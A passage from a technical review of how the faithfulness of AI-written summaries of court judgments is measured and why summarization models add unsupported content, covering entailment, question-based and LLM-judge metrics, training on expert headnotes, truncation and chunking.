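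Averaging sentence scores also hides errors that the entailment model does detect. If one false sentence in a 35-sentence summary scores 0.05 where a true one would have scored 0.90, the overall score falls by only 0.024. An editor would learn more from the individual sentence scores.

Taking the highest probability also means that SummaC can score a rejected view as faithful. If a summary copied the High Court's view in the Uber case without attributing it, the Supreme Court's sentence recounting that view would entail it almost perfectly, and SummaC would give it a top score.

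### What a SummaC score of 0.6 means

Deroy and colleagues ran SummaC, NEPrec and NumPrec on all their summaries. The table gives some of the results for the 100 Indian judgments, along with the prompt used where they tried several.

| System | SummaC | NEPrec | NumPrec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive systems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Legal-LED, trained further on Indian judgments | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.976 |
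| Text-davinci-003, detailed prompt | 0.694 | 0.831 | 0.957 |
| Legal-LED | 0.656 | 0.719 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, short prompt with a target length | 0.596 | 0.942 | 0.978 |
| Llama 2 70B, short prompt with a target length | 0.558 | 0.883 | 0.921 |

Extractive summaries score 1.0 because every sentence appears word for word in the judgment. Across the UK and Indian judgments, models without further training on judgments from the same country scored between about 0.56 and 0.69.

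A faithfulness score of 0.6 is an average of estimated probabilities, so it does not mean that 40% of the summary is invented. It could come from a summary in which six sentences out of ten score 1 and the rest score 0, or from one in which every sentence scores 0.6. Rewording and merging lower the probabilities even when the content is true.

Human-written summaries show how large this effect can be. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) scored 351 human-written summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. The average score was 0.33 with SummaC-Conv and 0.38 with SummaC-ZS. If these scores measured the share of supported content, the writers would have made up nearly two-thirds of what they wrote. The scores are not directly comparable with the Indian ones, because Mujahid and colleagues tested each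 summary sentence only against the most similar parts of the judgment. But they make it very hard to treat 0.6 as a sign of widespread invention.

SummaC also fails to rank the models sensibly. It scored Legal-LED higher on the Indian judgments than GPT-4 Turbo with any of its four prompts, even though Legal-LED placed an Indian land dispute in the "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana" and GPT-4 Turbo did far better on names and numbers. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo rewords more, but nobody counted the errors in the two sets of summaries.

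The same doubt applies to the rise in Legal-LED's score from 0.656 to 0.855 after training on Indian judgments. Deroy and colleagues no longer found American courts in the summaries they read, so some of the improvement is probably real. If the model also learned to keep closer to the judgment's wording, that would have raised the score too.

### Larger passages, and what length does to them

AlignScore gives the model more context than a single sentence. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it works. The underlying model, RoBERTa, learned from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and recognizing paraphrases. A program cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences. The model then estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence, and the program keeps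 the best chunk for each sentence and averages the results:

AlignScore = (1/*N*) × Σ*ⱼ* max*ₖ* *A*(chunk *k*, sentence *j*)

*A* is the estimated support, from 0 to 1. A chunk of 350 tokens is about 250 words of a judgment, enough to connect "she" with a name two sentences earlier. In the SOCA case, a single chunk might mention the woman, the agency, the settlement and clause 4.5. To catch the error, the model would have to give that chunk a low score despite the matching words, and give every other chunk a low score too.

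The more chunks a judgment is split into, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly appear to support a false sentence. If each chunk has a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* chunks does is 1 − 0.995*ⁿ*.

| Source | Approximate tokens | Chunks | Chance of at least one false support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short news article | 700 | 2 | 1% |
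| An average CanLII decision | 4,900 | 14 | 7% |
| An average UK Supreme Court judgment in UK-Abs | 20,000 | 58 | 25% |
| An average Multi-LexSum case file (long summaries) | 104,000 | 296 | 77% |

The 0.5% is an illustrative assumption, and the last row is for whole case files. Real chunks are not independent because they share parties, vocabulary and legal issues. False support will therefore tend to cluster around certain sentences, and the true chance of at least one false match is probably lower than the table shows. Still, a measure that works well on news gives a false sentence many more chances to pass when the source is long.

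A true summary sentence can also score poorly when its evidence is spread across a long judgment. For example, a summary might say "The Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, and the Supreme Court dismissed Uber's appeal". The judgment may report the first decision near the beginning and the second at the end, in different chunks. AlignScore never combines the two chunks, so neither scores well for the whole sentence.

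Mujahid and colleagues found signs of this in the human rights judgments. They calculated each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the judgment. A high average suggests a broad statement whose evidence lies in many places. Faithfulness scores fell as the average rose, and AlignScore's were among those that fell most sharply. Nobody had checked these summary sentences for errors, so some of the low scores may have reflected real ones. But experts wrote the sentences, and there is no obvious reason why their broad statements should so often be false.

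The amount of surrounding text affected scores even more. Mujahid and colleagues ran AlignScore on the judgment sentences most similar to each summary sentence instead of on 350-token chunks. The same human-written summaries averaged 0.36 with those sentences alone, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.64 with two on each side. A published AlignScore therefore means little unless readers know how much of the source the model received.

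### Rewording that changes the score

A good measure should give two summaries with the same meaning about the same score. To test whether measures do this, Mujahid and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the human rights summaries in seven ways. Paraphrasing lowered the average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38, and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21. Inserting a sentence from the judgment that was unrelated to the summary's main points raised these averages to 0.58 and 0.42. A model's developers could therefore improve its scores by having it copy irrelevant sentences.

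MiniCheck, a model built to check statements against documents, was much steadier, giving the original summaries 0.84 and the paraphrases 0.85. The version tested has 7 billion parameters and can take in 32,000 tokens, enough for most of these judgments.

MiniCheck's average dropped to 0.40 when GPT-4o rewrote the summaries with negations that were supposed to preserve the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues treat this as a weakness of MiniCheck, but the rewrites may have changed the meaning. In one example they print, from a set of scientific summaries, a statement that certain programs learn from observations becomes a statement that they do not, which MiniCheck would be right to reject. An automatic check also found that 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries contradicted the originals, compared with 3% or less for the other kinds of rewriting. The paraphrasing results are therefore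 much better evidence than the negation results.

### Questions and answers

Measures based on questions test one detail at a time. Wang and colleagues started from the idea that if a summary is faithful, a question should get similar answers from the summary and the source. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared ways of carrying out each step and combined the best:

1. A program selects phrases from the summary, such as "£4.5m", to serve as answers.
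2. A model writes a question for each answer, such as "How much did the agency try to recover?"
3. A second model answers the question from the source.
4. A third model scores how closely the two answers match.

The program first removes questions that cannot be answered even from the summary, because those questions are probably faulty. The final score is the average over the remaining questions, and any question the source does not answer scores zero.

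For the SOCA case, the source might yield "US $2.5m" or no answer. Either result would lower the score and show an editor which phrase to check. Identifying the phrase is the method's main advantage over SummaC and AlignScore, which give one number for the whole sentence. On news summaries, Fabbri and colleagues found that QAFactEval outperformed the best entailment measure they tested, and that combining the two worked better still.

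Long judgments make the third step harder. A judgment may give different sums for what the agency claimed, what a lower court allowed and what the parties settled for. "What was the amount?" could refer to any of these, whereas "How much did the agency try to recover?" identifies the first. The method also selects nouns and names as answers, so it can miss errors in verbs. In the flag case, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly wrote that the Supreme Court *rejected* an interest that the court had assumed to be valid. A question about which state or interest was involved would get the right answer from both the summary and the judgment.

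*QuestEval* (2021) describes a variant that also writes questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. This usefully penalizes omissions, but a low score may then reflect omissions rather than invented content. Fabbri and colleagues left these questions out for that reason. Question-based measures are also slow. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, two of them processed 23 and 34 news articles a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430.

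### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can do the whole comparison, given the judgment, the summary and instructions. In a typical version, described in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025), GPT-4o received the source and a numbered list of summary sentences. For each sentence, it had to answer "yes" if the source supported everything in it and "no" otherwise. The score is the share of sentences that got a "yes".

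Because the judge model has the whole source, it can combine distant passages, and a prompt can tell it to check who made each statement. It could catch the £4.5m error by finding the real sum or finding that the judgment gives none. But the procedure doesn't ensure that it checks the source, and it may accept a fluent false sentence as easily as a person would. A.X 3.1 Light accepted the false account of the Korean mortgage case in this kind of task.

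Some judge measures still rely on the reference summary, such as FineSurE and the checklist in *GAVEL*. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) ran FineSurE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on summaries of stories and television episodes. As they describe it, the model extracts key facts from the generated summary and the reference, then matches them, so FineSurE shares *GAVEL*'s problem with true facts that the expert omitted. They also used ROUGE, AlignScore and QAFactEval, but because they considered automatic measures unreliable, two team members evaluated summaries of five stories by hand.

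Every measure that checks the summary strictly against the source will also mark down a true addition that the source lacks.

### How well the measures agree with lawyers

To test whether any of these scores can be trusted on judgments, researchers need summaries that lawyers have already assessed. Zhong and Litman collected 50 such summaries, all of Canadian court opinions from CanLII. The opinions averaged 2,874 words, which is short by the standards of UK judgments, and the summaries averaged 208. Three fine-tuned versions of LED, a small model for long documents, generated the summaries. Two of them used information about which passages state the issues, reasons and conclusions.

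Two annotators, each with a law degree and at least four years of legal experience, compared every summary with the opinion and the reference summary. Each annotator gave the summary one of four ratings for factual consistency and could explain the choice. Zhong and Litman averaged the two ratings and separated the summaries with moderate or severe inconsistencies from the rest.

The lawyers who did the annotation refined the guidelines over several sessions, then met with one of the researchers to settle their disagreements. Two disagreements remained because the lawyers had read the instructions in different but reasonable ways. The paper reports no agreement coefficient, so it is unclear how often the lawyers agreed before they talked. If they often disagreed, no automatic measure could be expected to match their final labels closely.

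Zhong and Litman also proposed two improvements to existing measures, based on *discourse structure*, the way the parts of a text relate to each other. They used a program that divides a text into units of about a clause and arranges them in a tree, which shows which units carry the main points and which only support them. In 3,138 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and US government reports, unfaithful sentences tended to be less central to the summary than faithful ones. Most types of error were also more common in sentences with several clauses.

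Their first improvement, re-weighting, lowers the scores of such sentences before averaging. If *s* is a sentence's original score, *x* its centrality and *x̄* the average centrality in the summary, the new score is:

*s*\* = (*s*^(1 + *x̄* − *x*))^(1 + *αh*)

Here *h* is the height of the sentence's own tree, which is 0 for a single clause, and *α* is a setting fixed at 1. Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, a larger exponent makes it smaller. Suppose a sentence scores 0.80 and its centrality is 0.5, against an average of 0.7. The first exponent is 1.2, which reduces the score to 0.77. The score stays there if the sentence is a single clause, but if its tree has a height of 2, the second exponent is 3 and the score drops to 0.45. The formula penalizes complicated sentences whether or not they are true, which is risky in a measure for legal writing.

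For the second improvement, Zhong and Litman split the source where the tree branches, at either its first or second level, because fixed chunks can separate sentences that belong together. They cut any part that was still too long into fixed chunks.

The measure of success was *ROC-AUC*. Each summary that the lawyers found consistent is paired with each one that they did not, and ROC-AUC is the percentage of pairs in which the consistent summary gets the higher score. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 50.

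| Measure | Original | With re-weighting | Source split at first level | Source split at second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 73.52 | 76.57 | 59.43 | 67.05 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.71 | | | |
| InFusE | 63.43 | 66.29 | | |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters, by sentence | 61.14 | 59.81 | 68.95 | 72.57 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 60.19 | | | |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 55.81 | | | |

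InFusE adds source sentences to the evidence one at a time until the passage is suitable, and LongDocFACTScore checks each summary sentence against the most similar parts of the source. The smaller MiniCheck achieved its best result, 73.71, with both improvements.

AlignScore with re-weighting did best, but it still put almost one pair in four in the wrong order. The larger MiniCheck was barely better than guessing, although its scores for the human rights summaries were steady under rewording. A measure can therefore be stable and still fail to separate good summaries from bad ones.

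The sample is too small to settle which measure is best. The published percentages are consistent with pairing each of 15 summaries with each of 35 others, for a total of 525 pairs. Re-weighting improved AlignScore by 16 pairs. Zhong and Litman report this improvement as statistically significant, but a score of 73.5 from so few summaries has a margin of error of about 15 points. Splitting the source by its structure helped MiniCheck and hurt AlignScore, so the results do not support a general rule about splitting.

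GPT-4o's result probably understates what a judge model can do. The summaries averaged about eight sentences, and counting "yes" answers gives an eight-sentence summary only nine possible scores, so many pairs of summaries would tie. The version tested also dates from May 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Because the lawyers rated whole summaries, the comparison does not show whether any measure gave its lowest score to the sentence that was wrong. An editor would need to know that before using the scores to choose which sentences to check against the judgment.

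## How training summaries teach models to add unsupported content

One proposed cause of unsupported content is the expert summaries that researchers train models on. Experts sometimes add facts they know that are not in the judgment. A model trained to reproduce their summaries learns to add facts too, but without the knowledge that made the experts' additions true.

### What the training objective rewards

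During fine-tuning, the model receives the source and the expert's summary up to a certain point, then estimates how probable each possible next token is. Training makes the token that the expert actually wrote more probable, by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ*ₜ* ln *P*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the source, *yₜ* is token *t* of the expert's summary, and *P* is the probability the model gave that token. The formula does not measure whether the source supports the token. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a model can therefore give high probability to a summary that is inconsistent with its source.

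Suppose a training set contains 100 judgments about rented housing, none of which names the statute involved. The expert-written headnotes for 80 of them include the phrase "under the Tenancies Act 1985", and the other 20 headnotes omit it. Nothing in the judgments indicates which headnotes will include it. If the model gives the phrase a probability of *q*, its average loss at that point is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

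| Probability of adding the statute (*q*) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

The loss is lowest when the model adds the Act with probability 0.80, the rate at which the experts added it. A model that almost never adds it has a loss seven times as high. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, the trained model will cite the Act in every housing case, including those under a later Act.

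The outcome is worse if the experts cite different statutes. Suppose the 80 headnotes cite 40 Acts, two headnotes for each, and the judgments again contain no clue. The model still learns to write "under the" with a probability of 0.80, but after those words it can give each Act a probability of only 1 in 40, so it will usually cite the wrong Act.

Researchers call a mismatch between a document and its reference summary *source-reference divergence*. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, names it as one of the main reasons for extrinsic hallucinations. The way researchers collect data can create this mismatch. XSum, a widely used news dataset, uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary of the rest, and the survey cites a finding that 76.9% of these summaries contain unfaithful content. Legal collections can have a similar problem. Writers at the Civil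 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse often have notes from whoever handled the case before them, but a model given only the court documents does not.

A model can also learn the added facts themselves from its training summaries. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that 30% of the names and other entities in BART's XSum summaries were missing from the article, and that half of these were true. To find where the true ones came from, the researchers trained one model on XSum and another on a different news collection, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same names. Many of the true additions were probable only for the model trained on XSum, which suggests that BART learned them from the training summaries and not from its earlier general training.

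### Removing the additions from the training data

If the training summaries cause additions, cleaning them should reduce additions. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues tested this on medical records in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024). Two medical students compared 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients against one section of the hospital notes, and marked 286 statements that the section contradicted or did not support. Most were not mistakes, since the doctors had access to much more than that section. The researchers removed or replaced these statements, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

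On 20 new cases, the model trained on the originals averaged 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, close to the doctors' 2.86. The model trained on cleaned summaries averaged 1.55. It left out no more key facts than the other model, so the improvement did not come just from writing less. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, and the two averages differ by only about one and a half standard errors when treated as independent samples. After cleaning, 60% of the errors remained, so the training summaries were at most part of the cause.

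*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports a similar result for summaries of charts. The researchers used an entailment model to delete unsupported sentences from the training summaries, and hallucinations dropped significantly. However, the filter missed some unsupported content, and the trained model became terse, with 28% of its summaries only one sentence long. To reduce intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, the researchers had to give the model more context in its input and put related items closer together. This fits the theory, which explains only why a model adds material.

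A less resource-intensive method, loss truncation, ignores the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that unsupported text is harder to predict. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that the method performs worse when this assumption is false. In the housing example, the unsupported text is easier to predict. Once the model gives adding the statute a probability of 0.80, a headnote that adds it has a loss of 0.22 at that point and one that leaves it out has a loss of 1.61, so truncation would discard the faithful headnotes. Habits that experts share are the hardest to filter out this way, and legal publishers train their writers to follow the same conventions.

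### What experts add to summaries of legislation

*Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such additions in law. It uses two collections, neither of which contains judgments. EUR-Lex-Sum has 1,504 European Union legal acts, averaging 12,000 tokens, with summaries of about 800 tokens. Légibase is a private collection of French legal and regulatory texts for local authorities, with summaries by experts who follow changes in the law.

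The researchers extracted the laws, organizations, places and people named in each text. They report that 66% of those in the EU act summaries and 68% of those in the French summaries do not appear in the source. Their breakdown by type adds up to about 62% for the EU acts, rather than the reported 66%, but matches the 68% for the French texts.

One example shows why the figures are so high. Regulation 2019/980, adopted in March 2019, sets out what a prospectus for investors must contain. The expert's summary also lists Regulation 2020/1273, an amendment from the following year that the source could not have mentioned. The addition is useful to people who must comply with the rules, but a model that reads only the 2019 text cannot infer it.

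Bendahman and colleagues therefore wanted the model to make more additions of the kind experts make, and fewer of other kinds. They looked for candidate additions in the rest of the collection by building a graph that links each document to the entities it names, its subject and similar documents. For a given document, they collected entities up to three links away and dropped any that the document already contained.

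This worked only moderately well. For EU acts, the search found 36% of the expert-added laws that appeared in the collection, and only 21% of the laws it returned were ones the experts had added. The graph also cannot supply laws that no document in the collection mentions, which by the paper's counts made up about 60% of the experts' additions to the EU summaries.

The researchers then put 20 of the retrieved entities, chosen at random but balanced by type, before the source text and fine-tuned LED to write the summary from both. They varied the model's input in training and in use. The table gives results for EU acts. The last column is calculated from the paper's figure for the share of generated entities that do occur in the source.

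| List given in training | List given in use | Experts' additions reproduced | Entities not in the expert's summary | Entities not in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19% | 73% | 76% |
| Experts' additions | Retrieved | 23% | 78% | 75% |
| Experts' additions and retrieved | Retrieved | 30% | 68% | 66% |
| Retrieved | Retrieved | 29% | 68% | 65% |
| Experts' additions | Experts' additions | 38% | 60% | 65% |
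| No fine-tuning (Mixtral 8x7B) | None | 10% | 76% | 81% |

The model in the second row was trained on perfect lists and then given poor ones. It reproduced slightly more of the experts' additions than the model without a list, but a larger share of the entities in its summaries were absent from the expert's summary. Adding retrieved entities to the training lists fixed this, presumably because the model learned that some items on a list are irrelevant.

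Bendahman and colleagues call the share of entities missing from the expert's summary the rate of "non-factual" hallucination, which is misleading because it includes entities that the source names. In the third row, 14 of the 68 percentage points are entities from the source that the expert left out. The share of entities found in neither the source nor the expert's summary fell from 66% with no list to 54%, a real improvement, but from a very high level.

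On the French texts, the list did not achieve its main aim. The model reproduced 9% or 10% of the experts' additions with a list and 9% without one. The share of entities absent from the expert's summary did fall, from 94% to 81%.

In the first row, about two-thirds of the experts' entities and three-quarters of LED's were absent from the source, so LED may have copied the experts' habit. Mixtral's result in the last row weakens the evidence for this, because Mixtral did even worse despite being a general-purpose model with only a basic prompt and no training on these summaries. Either it had another reason to add names, or the matching program failed to recognize many names that were in the source. The program that extracted organizations, places and people was trained on Indian court judgments, so some failures on EU and French texts are likely. Nobody evaluated enough of the generated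 summaries by hand to settle the question.

### Whether readers want the additions

Bendahman and colleagues argue that expert additions help readers fully understand a document, and that a system that removes everything absent from the source would produce worse summaries than the experts do. This is plausible for people who monitor changes in legislation.

But a reader can't tell a good addition from a bad one. In the third row of the table, 66% of the entities were not in the source, and only 8% of all entities matched an addition by the expert that occurred elsewhere in the collection. This means only about one in eight of the entities missing from the source had such a match. Some of the others may be relevant too, but the reader would have to look up each one.

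The paper's own examples have the same problem. A summary of Regulation 2017/1938, on gas supplies, correctly adds Regulation 347/2013, as the expert did, but misnumbers the main document as 2017/1939. A sentence can also be wrong even when it includes the same names as the expert's summary. A generated summary of the prospectus rules mentions Regulation 2020/1273, which counts as a success, but says only that certain requirements are "also mentioned" there, leaving out the useful fact that it amended the regulation being summarized.

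Experts have less reason to add outside content when they summarize judgments than when they summarize regulations. A judgment is a finished decision, whereas a regulation stays in force and changes, and the main purpose of a headnote is to state what the court decided. Heddaya and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in each summary that did not appear in the US Supreme Court's opinion, and the official syllabuses had the lowest share of all the summaries compared. New words do not necessarily add new facts, but this result suggests that the syllabuses stay much closer to their sources than the EU summaries do.

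After fine-tuning on those syllabuses, Mistral 7B had the highest share, at 41.7%, and the most factual errors. A model can therefore stray from the source even when its training summaries stay close to it, so source-reference divergence can't be the only explanation for Mistral's mistakes.

### American courts in Indian and British cases

Deroy and colleagues found American courts and statutes in Legal-LED's summaries of Indian and UK judgments, and these also come from training. For example, the model named a "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana". Ludhiana is in Punjab, so the model seems to have taken the place from the case and the rest of the name from its training on American litigation.

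In training, those American names were probably in the sources, because an American case file normally includes the court's name. But the loss is the same whether the model finds a name in the source or predicts it because nearly every summary contains it. Both methods give the right answer for American sources, but only the first works for an Indian source. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, propose a similar explanation for news, in which a text's topic triggers words typical of that topic at the expense of the text's details.

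Further training on local judgments and their expert summaries removed mentions of the American courts from the summaries that Deroy and colleagues read. The average SummaC score rose from 0.628 to 0.835 on the UK judgments and by about as much on the Indian ones.

Training on the local summaries made the model more faithful, even though expert summaries sometimes contain statements that are not in the judgment. This seems at first to contradict the theory. Closer copying may explain part of the rise in SummaC, but the share of numbers and names in the Indian summaries that were missing from the judgment also fell. If closer copying caused that fall, it prevented real errors.

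The results are compatible because the experiment compared local summaries with American ones, rather than imperfect summaries with clean ones. Any local training can greatly improve a model that tends to name the wrong country's courts. Most of the content in a headnote comes from the judgment, so training on headnotes mostly rewards the model for using the source. Even if the model writes "the High Court" purely out of habit, that phrase is far more likely to be right in an Indian case than "U.S. District Court". The unsupported statements in the headnotes could still do harm, as the medical experiment suggests, but measuring that harm would require training on the same Indian headnotes with those statements removed.

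### Models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned

Most people who summarize a judgment with a language model today prompt a general-purpose model not fine-tuned on headnotes. Such a model has not been trained directly to imitate a particular publisher's additions. It may still have learned to add unsupported content from its pretraining text, which includes many summaries, but that is much harder to trace.

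*HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucination across several tasks, examined unsupported statements in summaries by several models. Of the 17 extrinsic errors, 11 came from one small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. The study also searched OLMo's training data and found 65.3% of the invented terms that it could check. Many words would appear in such a large body of text anyway, so this overlap does not show that the model learned to add them from flawed summaries.

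Results on judgments are consistent with this. In the study by Heddaya and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning was about as accurate as the official syllabuses. In *CJEUSumm*, Rataj, Steffes and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both to summarize decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, with one example or none. They inspected summaries manually and found no substantial problems with faithfulness, though they describe the inspection as anecdotal.

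Reference summaries can also influence a model when they are used as examples in a prompt. Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 five doctors' summaries to imitate, and it made 0.70 unsupported statements per summary. With five examples cleaned of unsupported statements it made 0.40, and with no examples 0.45. Those averages come from 14, 8 and 9 errors in 20 summaries each, so the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 left out the fewest key facts when it had no examples. A publisher that wants summaries in its house style has a reason to include examples or fine-tune on its own headnotes, but it should check them against the judgments first.

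## How the length of judgments leads to unsupported content

Even a faithful expert summary can teach a model to make unsupported statements if the model receives only part of the judgment, because the model's input doesn't support what the expert took from the missing pages. Having the model read the whole judgment in pieces avoids this problem but creates another, because the pieces depend on each other.

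### Cutting off the end

Truncation gives the model only the beginning of the source. The table shows roughly how much of an average source fits into each of four models, including PRIMERA, a small model for summarizing groups of documents.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Canadian decision (CanLII) | UK Supreme Court judgment (UK-Abs) | US case file (Multi-LexSum, long summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
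| BART | 1,024 | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| PRIMERA | 4,096 | 83% | 20% | 4% |
| LED | 16,384 | all | 82% | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | all | all | all |

Losing the end of a judgment is a problem because the conclusion is usually there. Sonowal and Sadhu (2025), in *Structure-Aware Chunking for Abstractive Summarization of Long Legal Documents*, examined 50 Indian judgments and found 95% of the conclusions in the final fifth of the text. Dou and colleagues note that settlements and court monitoring also tend to appear near the end of US case files.

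Suppose a lawsuit about prison health care begins with a complaint and ends, 90,000 tokens later, with a settlement that requires the state to hire 12 nurses. The expert's summary reports both. During fine-tuning, LED reads the complaint but not the settlement, so it can at best learn what settlements in such lawsuits usually require. After training, it tends to write plausible settlement terms for lawsuits whose endings it has not read.

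If this happened often, models with longer windows should write clearly more faithful summaries of case files. The scores that Santosh and colleagues report support this only weakly. LED's window is four times as long as PRIMERA's, but its average AlignScore on the long summaries was 64.2, compared with 62.5 for PRIMERA, and the two were about equal on the short summaries. Unlimiformer, which has no input limit because it retrieves the most relevant parts of the source as it writes, scored 66.2 on the long summaries. But it also beat LED by two points on Canadian decisions, most of which fit in LED's window, so its advantage on case files probably has another cause. AlignScore is also a poor measure for sources this long.

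### Splitting the judgment into chunks

Chunking lets the model process the whole judgment, but it processes each chunk without the text that explains it. A judge may introduce someone once as "Mr Rao, the appellant" and write only "the appellant" after that. Suppose Mr Rao is suing over a lease, and a later chunk discusses a precedent in which a different appellant forged a lease. The model summarizes that chunk as "The appellant had forged the lease", which is true of the precedent. Once the program joins the partial summaries, the sentence wrongly implies that Mr Rao committed forgery. SummaC would probably miss this error.

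Sonowal and Sadhu found a milder case of this in a real judgment. The facts section introduced a three-party agreement dated January 1, 2020, and named it "the Agreement". The model summarized the court's analysis separately and wrote, "The court found that the said Agreement was valid." In the joined summary, nothing nearby identified the agreement. A reader would have to guess which agreement was meant, and would guess wrong if the summary had just mentioned another contract.

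Chunking also forces the model to write about every part of the judgment at similar length. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, set the target for each chunk as follows:

target words = words in the chunk × (words in the expert's summary ÷ words in the judgment)

In an average Indian test judgment, each 1,024-word chunk gets about 200 words of summary, whether it contains the ruling or a long quotation from a statute. Deroy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but saw no simple way to tell in advance which chunks matter most.

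Expert summaries give some parts of a judgment much more space than others. Arjun and Madasamy (2025), in *SCaLAR_NITK @ JUSTNLP Legal Summarization (L-SUMM) Shared Task*, used a program to label the role of each sentence in Indian judgments and their expert summaries. Sentences stating the decision took up 3.6 times as large a share of the summaries as of the judgments. For the respondent's arguments, the ratio was 0.23. A system that treats all chunks equally will therefore write much more about those arguments than an expert would, and each extra sentence could report an argument without attributing it to the respondent.

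### What the chunk-size tests measured

Longer chunks should keep more names and roles together with the text that explains them. Deroy and colleagues compared chunk sizes on the 100 Indian test judgments, but they chose a size by how much the summaries overlapped with the headnotes, and shorter chunks scored higher. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ROUGE-2 F1 score was 0.181 for chunks of 1,024 words and 0.163 for chunks of 2,048. A version of the model with a 16,000-token window, given chunks of up to 8,192 words, scored 0.149. Text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 70B also scored higher with shorter chunks. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble with the context in larger chunks, and used 1,024-word chunks for them in the rest of the study.

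The checks against the judgments themselves favour the longer chunks. The table compares the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with essentially the same prompt.

| Judgments | Largest chunk | Names found in the judgment | Numbers found in the judgment | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1,024 words | 90.1% | 95.6% | 0.573 |
| Indian | 8,192 words | 94.4% | 97.5% | 0.633 |
| UK | 1,024 words | 92.1% | 93.3% | 0.570 |
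| UK | 8,192 words | 95.6% | 98.1% | 0.644 |

With longer chunks, the share of names in the summaries that did not appear in the judgment fell by more than 40% in both countries. The share of unmatched numbers fell from 4.4% to 2.5% in the Indian summaries and from 6.7% to 1.9% in the UK ones. The shorter chunks scored higher on ROUGE, so choosing the chunk size by ROUGE would have led to more unmatched names and numbers.

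The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of the model may differ in more than their windows. The long-window version also had higher ROUGE precision and lower recall on the Indian judgments, which suggests that it wrote shorter summaries. It also did not always read the whole judgment at once. Deroy and colleagues write that a large majority of the UK judgments fit into a single chunk of 8,192 words, which is hard to reconcile with their average length of 14,476 words. GPT-4 Turbo received every judgment whole, and with a similar prompt it matched 93.7% of names and 95.5% of numbers on the UK judgments, less than GPT-3.5 Turbo with long chunks. Removing the joins helps, but a bigger window does not guarantee further improvement.

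### Dividing a judgment by its parts

Splitting a judgment between the facts and the arguments should do less harm than splitting it in the middle of an argument. Sonowal and Sadhu therefore divided each judgment into facts, arguments and analysis, and conclusion. One version of their program looked for phrases such as "Learned counsel for the petitioner submits", and another had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the sentences where the later parts began. Legal-Pegasus, which reads 1,024 tokens at a time, then summarized each part, in several chunks if necessary.

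In a dispute over family property, the summary made from ordinary chunks reported the findings of the trial court and the High Court but left out the final ruling. The only dismissal it mentioned was of a separate petition. The summaries made from the divided judgment stated that the court dismissed the appeal.

Across 400 Indian judgments, the average gains were small. ROUGE-2 rose from 19.2 with ordinary chunks to 20.5 with Gemini's divisions, and ROUGE-L rose from 23.3 to 23.5. Dividing by phrases lowered ROUGE-L slightly, which Sonowal and Sadhu attribute to lost references like "the said Agreement". Such references are indeed lost, but a drop of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to support that explanation. They also tried three ways of dividing the summary's length among the parts, which made almost no difference to the scores.

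Arjun and Madasamy grouped neighbouring sentences with the same role into chunks, and their ROUGE-2 score rose from 18.8 to 20.4. They had also retrained Legal-Pegasus on text with role labels, so the chunking may not explain the whole gain. They warn that the summarizer learns to rely on the labels even when the labels are wrong. If the labelling program marks a lawyer's submission as "Decision", the summary may well present it as the ruling.

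Neither team measured faithfulness. Dividing a judgment by its parts can preserve a ruling that ordinary chunking loses, but whether it reduces unsupported statements is unknown.

### Summaries of summaries

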